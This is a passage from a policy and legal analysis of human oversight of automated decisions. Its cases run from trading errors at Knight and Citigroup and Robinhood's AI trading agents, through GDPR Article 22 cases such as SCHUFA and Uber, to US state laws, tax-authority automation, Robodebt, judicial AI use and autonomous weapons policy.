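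Human intervention then made the problem worse. While trying to find the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and incoming orders activated Power Peg there too. Knight was averaging nearly 1,500 trades a second, so staff had little time to investigate. They needed a quick way to stop the router before they understood the fault, but Knight had no written procedure for such an incident.

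The SEC charged Knight with violating the Market Access Rule in its first case under the rule, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

### Citigroup, May 2022

At Citigroup, a trader made the mistake, and several safeguards depended on that same trader. On 2 May 2022, the trader, who was based in London, wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which published its findings in May 2024, the trader entered 58 million in the quantity field instead of the value field. This created a basket worth $444 billion.

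A pop-up window presented 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader could dismiss the window without reading the rest, and did. A warning like this has very little chance of catching a mistake, so the formula for setting a permission threshold gives it almost no value. The number of warnings may even have made the important ones harder to notice.

Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the basket. The other $189 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended, went to an algorithm that was to sell it in pieces over the day. The FCA found that Citigroup had no hard block that would have rejected the whole basket. Checks on individual parts of the order did not adequately replace one, because each part could be acceptable even though the total was absurd.

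The algorithm sold about $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after submitting it. That was about 24 times the intended sale, but less than 1% of what had reached the algorithm. The slow execution and the cancellation therefore prevented a far larger loss. Citigroup's real-time monitoring did not work as well. The FCA found that staff took too long to escalate internal alerts about the trade.

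The sale coincided with a brief fall in some European share indices. The FCA fined Citigroup about £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of UK banks, fined it about £33.9 million. In 2024, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls to follow up on the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries. ESMA doesn't name a firm linked to the crash, but its advice on parent orders and on warnings that need an active response closely fits what happened at Citigroup.

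Having a human in the loop did not prevent this error, because the trader approved their own mistake. A second person might have caught it, but a hard limit on basket size would have stopped it more reliably and without delay.

### When a retail customer's agent trades

Banks and brokers have risk departments to set limits and monitor algorithms, but an individual who lets an AI agent trade usually has to do both alone.

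The US broker Robinhood, which is popular with individual investors, opened its trading platform to customers' own AI agents on 27 May 2026 (Robinhood, 2026). The agent can trade only with money the customer puts into a separate account. The customer is notified of every trade and can disconnect the agent by pressing a button. This puts the customer on the loop, but only while they are monitoring the notifications. As with a kill function, disconnecting the agent does not reverse the purchases it has already made.

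Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* states that a connected agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including those in which it cannot trade. The limit on trading therefore protects only the money in those accounts.

The separate account works as a cumulative limit on losses. At launch, agents could only buy shares outright and sell them, so a customer who deposited $1,000 could lose no more than that. Robinhood said it would add options, futures and other products. It warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment, so the deposit would no longer cap the loss if an agent could use them.

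Robinhood said in its launch announcement that agents would preview orders with customers "when appropriate". Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* describes an early version in which an agent had one tool for simulating an order, which returned warnings, and another for placing it. It does not say that the agent had to simulate an order before placing it, and it warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. This kind of preview offers less protection than a block outside the model.

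In late September 2026, Robinhood began offering agents inside its own app to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). Customers choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and give it instructions in plain English. They can limit how much the agent trades at a time and require final approval for each transaction. Roberts says customers can choose to require approval, whereas Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says the requirement is on by default. The difference matters because many people never change a default.

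Even a customer who starts with approvals on has a reason to turn them off. Robinhood has advertised "Loops", which let an agent follow a strategy continuously, including overnight, but if every trade needs approval, the agent has to wait until the customer wakes up. Robinhood told *Fortune* that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for outside agents and that agents were transacting on its platform nearly 30 million times a day, or around 200 times a day per account. If even a small share of these transactions are orders, approving each one would take up much of a customer's day.

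Under the reasoning in ESMA's briefing, an order would be algorithmic if the agent chose its timing or size, even if the customer approved it. EU rules don't govern Robinhood's US accounts, but the reasoning shows that tapping "approve" changes little about where the order came from.

Under Robinhood's terms, customers assume all risk for the orders that third-party agents place. The company says it does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit those agents. If a trade looks wrong, it offers to compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. This could help in a dispute, but the offer is not a promise to cover the loss.

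These terms may not settle every case. US securities law voids any agreement to waive compliance with it, so a broker can't escape its legal duties by having customers accept all the risk. It is harder to say which duties apply. Brokers must act in retail customers' best interest when they recommend a trade. According to Roberts, Robinhood maintains that hosting agents isn't financial advice and that an agent's suggestions are like those a customer might get from the internet or a friend. That comparison is more convincing for an outside agent that the customer chose and connected. For an agent in its own app, Robinhood selects the available models and supplies the tools, so it has more influence over what the customer sees. Roberts considers it unclear who would be legally liable if something went wrong.

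The Market Access Rule gives these customers limited protection. The broker that sends an order to an exchange must still check it for an abnormal price or size, but these checks would not stop an agent from losing a customer's whole deposit through a series of ordinary trades in unsuitable shares.

US lawmakers have questioned the SEC about these gaps. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reported in July that the questions followed Robinhood's launch. According to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*, Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee urged SEC chairman Paul Atkins to explain the agency's view of brokerage and investment advice provided through AI agents. They raised brokers' duties and AI developers' accountability. In the UK, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out expectations for firms, technology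 providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agentic AI in financial services.

FINRA, the industry body that regulates US brokers, has so far relied on existing rules. Its *Emerging Trend in GenAI* says that its observations on AI agents create no new requirements, and that its rules are meant to be technology-neutral and continue to apply. FINRA's next annual oversight report, published on 7 December 2026, is more cautious about agents' access to systems. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the suggested safeguards include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. These suggestions appear to concern agents that brokers use in their own work. A broker could therefore follow them and still let its customers' agents place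 orders through its trading systems.

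## Decisions about individuals that may not be left to a machine alone

European lawmakers began restricting machine-made decisions about people in the 1970s. France's 1978 data protection law barred courts from using an automated personality profile as a basis for any decision that assessed someone's behaviour. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for such a decision.

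The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended a similar rule to every member state. It covered decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate a person, such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018, and its Article 22 can apply even when the software does not evaluate anyone. A speeding fine issued automatically from a camera reading can therefore count as an automated decision.

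### The test in Article 22

Article 22 gives people a right "not to be subject to" certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so a company can break the rule even if nobody objects. Whether a decision is lawful depends on five questions, taken in order:

1. Is there a decision about a person?
2. Is it based solely on automated processing?
3. Does it have a legal or similarly significant effect on that person?
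4. If so, does an exception apply?
5. If one does, has the organisation put the required safeguards in place?

If the answer to any of the first three is no, Article 22 doesn't apply, although the rest of the GDPR still does.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that the term "decision" does little to limit the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR. Whether a decision is solely automated depends on whether a person took a real part in it, and European regulators agree that token involvement isn't enough. The GDPR's examples of a significant effect include online recruitment without human intervention.

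Three exceptions allow an organisation to automate the decision: if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Regulators interpret "necessary" strictly, so the contract exception normally does not apply if a less intrusive method would work. They accept in their guidelines that an employer with an exceptionally large number of applicants might need software to draw up a shortlist. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because workers are seldom free to refuse.

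Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards of its own. Sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, may be used only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Article 22 therefore doesn't always require a human in the loop, because when an exception applies, the machine can act first and the person may have to ask for human intervention.

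People can also ask how the decision was made. After an automated credit check, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract of about €10 a month. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

### A credit score that was itself the decision

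The first question arose in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay, and sells them to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in the judgment as OQ, she asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general account of its method, but treated the weighting of the data as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

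In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected that argument and held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every consumer loan application when the score was low.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, a clerk might be involved enough to take it outside Article 22. The bank could not explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it because it hadn't made the decision. By treating the score itself as the decision, the Court placed the duty to explain on SCHUFA.

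Under this solution, the status of a score depends on how someone else uses it. The same score could be a prohibited decision at a bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off, but a piece of information at a bank that weighs it against income and years of account history. The Court also didn't define "strongly", so lenders have a reason to describe the score as one factor among many.

The judgment didn't ban credit scoring. The Court of Justice left the referring German court to decide whether national law authorised SCHUFA's scores, and that court had already expressed serious doubts about whether the provision in question was compatible with EU law. In November 2025, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it calculated individual scores, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). PPC Land also reports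 that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

Uber's case concerned the second and third questions. The Dutch authority fined the company €824.99 million in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and published four days later. The case had started in France, where 171 drivers went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained to the French regulator. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands.

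The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, reports that the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The authority considered their effect significant because a driver whose account is blocked cannot take rides or earn money through Uber. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

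Uber disputes much of this. In Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, an Uber spokesperson called the fine disproportionate and said the company's policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions. Uber said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and were not made permanent without human review. It denied ever automating permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings.

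These replies answer different parts of the test. If people really did decide on every permanent deactivation, those decisions weren't solely automated and that part of the finding fails. The argument that the temporary suspensions were short is relevant only to how serious their effect was, and it is weaker because someone who lives on daily fares may feel the loss of even a few days' income. A chance to dispute a suspension afterwards doesn't make the original decision any less automated. Uber would also struggle to show that full automation was necessary for its contracts with drivers, because it says it already uses human reviewers.

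Uber also argued that few drivers were affected, and told Reuters that it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out other years and all the drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of turnover, compared with a legal maximum of 4%.

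The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, reports in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and that no court has given a final ruling.

A separate Dutch class action, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), would apply Article 22 much more broadly. The claimants argue that Uber's software also breaks the prohibition when it sets the pay for each ride and chooses which driver to offer it to. A single ride offer affects a driver far less than a deactivation, so the claim may depend on whether a court considers thousands of small decisions together. No court has yet accepted these allegations.

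### How the UK moved from restriction to permission

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026. Previously, an organisation needed one of the three exceptions to make significant decisions by machine alone. It may now do so on almost any lawful ground for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests.

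Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. As in the EU, the rules cover only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect.

Article 22B sets out the remaining restrictions. An organisation may not base a significant automated decision on sensitive data unless the person has explicitly consented, or the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. It also may not rely on "recognised legitimate interests" for such a decision. This is a new legal ground for purposes such as preventing crime or responding to emergencies. An organisation using it doesn't have to weigh its purpose against the interests of the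 person concerned, which may explain why Parliament didn't allow it for automated decisions.

Under Article 22C, the organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions concerning them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

Suppose a delivery company's software permanently closes a courier's account because of poor ratings. In France, a person would have to make that decision unless it fell under one of the three exceptions. In the UK, the company could rely on its legitimate interest in good service and let the software close the account, provided that it tells the courier and lets them have a person review the decision. The account would stay closed during the review unless the company chose to suspend the decision.

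Supporters of the change can point out that the old exceptions were narrow and uncertain, and that many automated decisions are routine and correct. But under the safeguards, the person affected now has to ask for a review, and some people won't know they can. In a Dutch survey reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention.

Article 22D allows the government, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations on which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful and which decisions count as significant. The government can therefore widen or narrow the rules considerably without a new Act.

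### The EU proposal to reword Article 22

The European Commission proposed its own rewording in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The current article begins with a prohibition and then lists exceptions, while the proposed version would begin by stating when organisations may make solely automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would turn the prohibition into a conditional permission.

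The three grounds would stay the same and much of the change is in emphasis, but the contract ground would become easier to use. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* explains that a company could automate a decision that is necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". A lender that needs to assess creditworthiness before lending would no longer lose the exception merely because its staff could do the assessment. Uber's use of human reviewers would also be weaker evidence against it in a similar case. A company would still have to show that the decision itself was necessary for the contract.

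The proposal isn't law. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early draft compromise text from the Council because it appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will probably settle its own in February 2027. The Council and Parliament will then negotiate a final version with the Commission.

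This proposal is separate from the part of the same package that amended the AI Act. That part, in force since July 2026, postponed some of the Act's deadlines. It did not change Article 22, which still has its original wording as of December 2026.

### Insurance denials in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Federal credit law, for example, requires a lender to give specific reasons for refusing a loan but doesn't require a person to make the decision. Rules on human involvement come mostly from the states and apply to particular kinds of decision.

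Health insurance is one of the clearest cases. Insurers often refuse to pay for treatment on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months using software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process didn't deny anyone care because it applied after patients had received treatment. Doctors had signed the rejections, so a rule requiring only a human signature would not have prevented them.

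Several states have since passed laws on such denials, with important differences in wording:

| State | Rule for decisions on medical necessity | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California | Only a physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may decide; AI may not deny, delay or modify care | January 2025 |
| Texas | An automated system may not make an adverse decision "wholly or partly" | September 2025 |
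| Nebraska | An AI-based algorithm may not be the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or modifying care | January 2026 |
| Arizona | A medical director must review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement | July 2026 |

Nebraska's wording is the closest to Article 22 and raises the same question of how much a person must do before the software is no longer the sole basis for a decision. California's SB 1120 requires the professional to consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Arizona's law bars the medical director from relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. A doctor who approves a denial every 1.2 seconds would struggle to satisfy either California's or Arizona's law.

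The Texas rule appears the strictest because it covers partial reliance, but insurers may still use software for administrative support and fraud detection. Its effect will depend on what counts as administrative support. Software that selects which pages of a medical file a doctor sees first might or might not qualify.

These laws concern unfavourable decisions, so an insurer can generally let software approve treatment without human involvement. This is a sensible place to draw the line, because a wrongful denial may harm a patient's health, while a wrongful approval mainly costs the insurer money, which gives it a financial reason to catch the mistake. However, the protection has a large gap because federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, and those plans cover most American workers who get insurance through their jobs.

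### Discipline and dismissal in California

California extended the requirement for human involvement to the workplace with Senate Bill 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. It applies from 1 July 2027. Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill by its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, in 2025. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's federation of labour unions sponsored SB 947 and that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing compliance costs and potential penalties.

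The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces in full, creates three levels of reliance on an automated system:

| Reliance on the system's output | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| Solely | The employer may not discipline or dismiss anyone on this basis |
| Primarily | A person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must notify the employee |
| Less than primarily | No corroboration or notice under this law |

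To corroborate the system's output, the reviewer uses either the data behind it or other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The notice must tell the employee that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom to contact. The employee can then request a description of their own data that the system used.

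The choice of evidence for corroboration could decide the outcome. For example, warehouse software might recommend dismissing a picker because her scanner was idle for 40 minutes on each of three days. A manager who checks the scanner log will find those gaps and may conclude that the software was right, whereas asking the picker's supervisor might reveal that the scanner was broken. The statute allows either method. The ban on using an output that the reviewer has found misleading protects the picker only if the reviewer investigates enough to discover that it is misleading.

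SB 947 doesn't define "solely" or "primarily". An employer could therefore argue that the software's recommendation was one of several considerations, and avoid both corroboration and notice. The law counters this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps employees considerably, because they can't see how their managers used a score. However, the burden shifts for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the law refers to discipline and termination. A court would probably treat a dismissal as covered, but an employer could contest that.

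The mismatch is left over from earlier versions of the bill. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that the bill once covered "workers" and the "deactivation" of their accounts, and at one point allowed workers to sue for damages. The final law covers employees and leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. California allows ride-hailing companies to treat drivers as independent contractors under certain conditions. A driver deactivated by software in Los Angeles would therefore probably have no protection under SB 947, although the decision would closely resemble those in the Dutch case.

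The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs an employer $50 in a manager's time, skipping it saves money unless the chance of a penalty exceeds one in ten. That estimate leaves out legal fees, court orders and the punitive damages the law also mentions, which could matter more to a large employer. Unions can also waive the law in a collective agreement that does so explicitly and provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

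### Broader rules in California and Colorado

California's privacy regulations cover more kinds of decision but place fewer limits on automation. From 1 January 2027, companies subject to the state's main privacy law must notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work or healthcare. They must also explain the decision on request and generally let people opt out. A company does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. The opt-out also has exceptions for some decisions about hiring, pay and the allocation of work.

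The regulations apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the company uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must, among other things, have the authority to change the decision. The regulations cover independent contractors, so the driver in Los Angeles may have rights under them. SB 947 expressly leaves them in force, so some employers will have to follow both.

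Colorado took a different approach in 2024 with the first broad state law on AI in important decisions. The law covered any AI system that was a "substantial factor" in such a decision, even if a person made the final choice. Companies objected to having to assess and manage the risk of discrimination, and legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, they replaced it with a narrower law that applies from 1 January 2027.

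The new Colorado law drops most of the risk-management duties and mainly requires companies to tell people about automated systems and give them a remedy. It applies when a system materially influences a decision about matters such as employment, lending, housing or insurance. After an unfavourable outcome, the person can ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, but the company has to provide that review only to the extent commercially reasonable. The law covers more decisions than Article 22 because it can apply even when a human makes the decision, but it doesn't prohibit a machine from deciding alone.

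### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

If a rule applies only when no human is involved, an organisation can try to avoid it by adding a human. Suppose a platform deactivates 10,000 accounts a year. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each case needs 2,500 hours, while one who clicks "confirm" after five seconds needs about 14. If regulators count the click as human involvement, the platform avoids the rule and still saves nearly as much labour as it would with full automation.

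The account holder is then worse off than under an openly automated system. No person has really considered the account holder's case, but the platform can deny the human intervention and right to contest that Article 22 would have guaranteed. It can also say, misleadingly, that a person made the decision.

Courts can examine whether human involvement in a decision was more than nominal. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's earlier deactivation of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber argued that its staff had been involved, but the court held that Uber hadn't shown their role was much more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated. A driver who brings such a case needs time, money and access to the company's records, so courts will never examine most nominal reviews.

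Legislators can also weaken the incentive to use a sham reviewer through the wording of the rule. The Texas and Colorado rules depend on the machine's influence on the decision, so adding a reviewer doesn't by itself take a decision outside the law. Arizona requires the reviewer to do something specific, which makes an empty review itself a violation. The UK's change also weakens the incentive, because companies there may usually automate the decision anyway, though they could still use a sham reviewer to try to avoid the duties to inform people and hear their objections.

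A company can evade a test based on influence in a different way, by claiming that its staff gave the software little weight. The company's own records are usually the best evidence of how much weight they gave it. If managers followed the software's recommendation in 998 of 1,000 dismissals, they may have agreed with it each time, but under SB 947 the employer would have to prove that they hadn't simply relied on it.

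## Public powers reserved to a person

Article 22 and its American counterparts protect people affected by a decision. An older limit on automation depends on who holds the power to decide. If a law gives a power to "an officer", or a constitution gives it to judges, a machine cannot exercise that power until another law allows it. Someone can challenge a machine's decision on the ground that nobody with the power made it, without showing that it was unfair or wrong.

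### The tax officer behind the notice

HMRC, the UK's tax authority, concluded in 2015 that Peter Groves, an employee, had underpaid his income tax by £166.80. It later penalised him for filing a tax return late. Under the Taxes Management Act 1970, he had to file a return only if "an officer of the Board" gave him notice to do so.

In *Groves v HMRC* (2018), the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals, cancelled the penalties. RPC's *Groves* (2018), a law firm's account, gives two reasons: no officer had signed the notice, and HMRC had not sent it for the purpose the Act allows. The second reason alone would have been enough, so the case is weaker authority against automation than its reputation suggests.

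Taxation's *Computer is not a person* (2017) summarises *Khan Properties*, an earlier case about a company's late return and the source of the best-known phrase in this area. The judge held that a "flesh and blood human being who is an officer of HMRC" had to assess the penalty. He also wanted the notice to name that officer, so that the company would know where to send an appeal.

HMRC's computers send out many notices, so requiring a named officer for each one would have been expensive. But First-tier decisions don't bind other judges, and in 2019 the Upper Tribunal rejected this requirement in a case about two other taxpayers, Rogers and Shaw. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it held that the Act required an officer's authority for the notice but did not require the notice to identify the officer. An officer could therefore approve the criteria for sending notices and let a computer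 apply them.

Parliament then removed most of what was left. Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, headed *HMRC: exercise of officer functions*, allows HMRC to do anything that a tax officer could do, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". Jesse Norman, the minister responsible, told MPs that the clause merely clarified the law (TheyWorkForYou, *HMRC*, 2020). The section also applies retrospectively, except to court and tribunal decisions that had become final before 11 March 2020 (Whiscombe, *Q&A*, 2024).

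In April 2020, in the case of another taxpayer, Marano, the First-tier Tribunal still looked for evidence that officers had approved the automated notices, and found it. Section 103 was in force by the time the case was heard on appeal. Simon's Tax Cases' *Marano v Revenue and Customs Commissioners* (2023) reports the Upper Tribunal's conclusion that HMRC no longer had to produce such evidence. The Court of Appeal dismissed Marano's further appeal in 2024.

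Most taxpayers lost little, because sending a reminder to file involves hardly any judgement. But section 103 covers much more than reminders. Some tax powers depend on an officer forming a view, for example that a taxpayer has been careless. It is harder to see how a computer could meet that condition, even if the law allows it to carry out the officer's functions.

### A letter that decided nothing

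In 2018, an Australian court also required a human mind to make the decision, but in that case the taxpayer lost. Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office a large sum, including interest, and had asked it to cancel the interest. An official typed details into a template, and a computer produced a letter offering to settle the debt for about A$839,000, a lump sum described as including interest. The official did not check the letter before it went out. Pintarich paid on time, but the tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

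In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally involves someone reaching a conclusion by a mental process and then expressing it outwardly. The letter looked like a decision to cancel the interest, but the official had never reached that conclusion, so there was no decision for Pintarich to enforce.

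Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology, since officials now leave some decisions partly or wholly to computers. He also objected to letting an authority disown a letter because it differed from what its official thought. This objection is convincing on the facts, since Pintarich had no way to discover what the official was thinking. The majority's test also rewards inattention, because officials can't be bound by letters they don't read.

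Legislation can solve the problem by treating the computer's output as the official's own decision. Australia's social security and migration laws do this, although the tax power in Pintarich's case had no such provision. If the computer program malfunctions in a migration case, the minister may replace its decision, but only with one more favourable to the applicant, so the government bears the risk of a faulty program.

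### Two ways to decide what officials may automate

Germany and Canada have general rules on when a public authority must involve a person in a decision. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion over the outcome nor a margin of assessment in applying the law. Discretion means a choice among several lawful outcomes. A margin of assessment arises when the law leaves the authority to judge whether a vague standard is met, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post.

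Under German tax law, tax offices may assess a return entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to look at it. Filling in the return's free-text box, which is for anything that doesn't fit the form, counts as such a reason. A taxpayer with an unusual case can therefore have an official look at it before the decision, without having to appeal afterwards.

Section 35a is an ordinary statute, so the legislature can make exceptions to it, including for discretionary decisions. Its main effect is to stop an authority from automating such decisions on its own initiative.

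Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, classifies decisions by how much harm they could do. A federal department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the score puts the system at one of four levels:

| Level | Likely effect of the decision | Who may make it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system alone |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system alone |
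| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person must make the final decision |

The two approaches can lead to opposite results. Suppose a law fixes a penalty of €50,000 for filing a particular report late, with no exceptions. The decision involves no discretion, so German legislators could automate it without departing from section 35a, even though the penalty might bankrupt a small firm. A discretionary grant of €100 would need an official to decide it. Under the Canadian directive, the penalty would probably need a human decision and the grant would not.

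Canada's test better reflects what matters to the person affected, but the department scores its own system and has an interest in a low score. The directive is also internal government policy, and it does not allow a department to automate a decision that a statute reserves to an officer. Germany's test is harder to manipulate, but it relies on the assumption that a computer can apply a rule correctly if the rule leaves no discretion.

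### When the code doesn't match the law

Australia's Robodebt programme shows what can go wrong with that assumption. Under social security law, the amount people could claim depended on their earnings in each fortnight. The software instead divided a person's annual income from tax records equally among the year's 26 fortnights.

A student might earn A$26,000 between July and December, then lose her job and claim benefits from January to June, when she had no income. The software would average her earnings over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and calculate that she had been overpaid for six months. This method is accurate only for people whose earnings hardly vary, and they are less likely to need benefits for part of the year.

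Officials had long compared tax and benefit records, but had treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, for example by contacting an employer. Robodebt left it to recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt calculated in this way. According to a later class action judgment, the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion in such debts from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

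Australian law already allowed computers to make social security decisions, but only under the law as written, and the programmers had coded a different rule. Requiring an officer to make the decisions would therefore not have solved the problem. An officer who used the same averages would also have acted unlawfully, though probably in far fewer cases.

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions by government, and the government began consulting on one in late 2024. Parliament has also amended the Privacy Act so that, from 10 December 2026, government agencies and many companies must explain in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs and what personal information the programs use. The change may help people find out that a program was involved in a decision, but it doesn't require anyone to check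 whether the program follows the law.

### Judges

Constitutions usually give judicial power to judges or to courts made up of judges. Germany's Basic Law, for example, entrusts it to "the judges". As of 2026, the law generally allows software to help a judge prepare a decision but not to decide the case. The rules differ mainly in how much help they allow.

Under guidance that the judiciary updated in October 2025, judges in England and Wales are personally responsible for everything produced in their name. The guidance allows the use of AI for tasks such as summarising text, but recommends against using it for legal research or analysis. Interim guidance for US federal courts, also from 2025, warns judges against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI.

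California required every state court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on its use by December 2025. Under the state's Rule 10.430, staff who use it must take reasonable steps to check its output. A separate, advisory standard covers judges' use of AI in deciding cases. The state is stricter about administrative uses of AI than about its use in judgments, perhaps because a binding rule could interfere with judicial independence.

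The EU's AI Act instead regulates the systems themselves. AI that helps a court research or interpret facts and law is classified as high-risk, and the Act's preamble states that a human must make the final decision. The 2026 amendments postponed the duties that apply to such systems until December 2027.

A judge's signature on an order doesn't guarantee that the judge made the decision. In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained serious errors, such as invented quotations. They later explained that a law clerk in one office and an intern in the other had used AI to draft the orders. Both judges had the authority to decide, and the orders carried their names, but the drafts were published before the usual review that should have made them the judges' own work.

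Courts automate some steps that involve no weighing of evidence. In Germany, a creditor can get a payment order through a largely automated procedure in which the court doesn't examine whether the debt exists. If the debtor objects, the matter can go to a judge. Software can handle cases without an objection because the court has no dispute to resolve.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

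The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. US diplomats have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that its meaning can vary with the weapon and the situation. For example, a warship's defensive gun can shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot, so the crew exercises judgement beforehand, by switching the gun on when an attack is likely and no civilian aircraft are nearby.

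A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Exceptions include some defensive systems that an operator supervises. The directive is Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can change it without Congress. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

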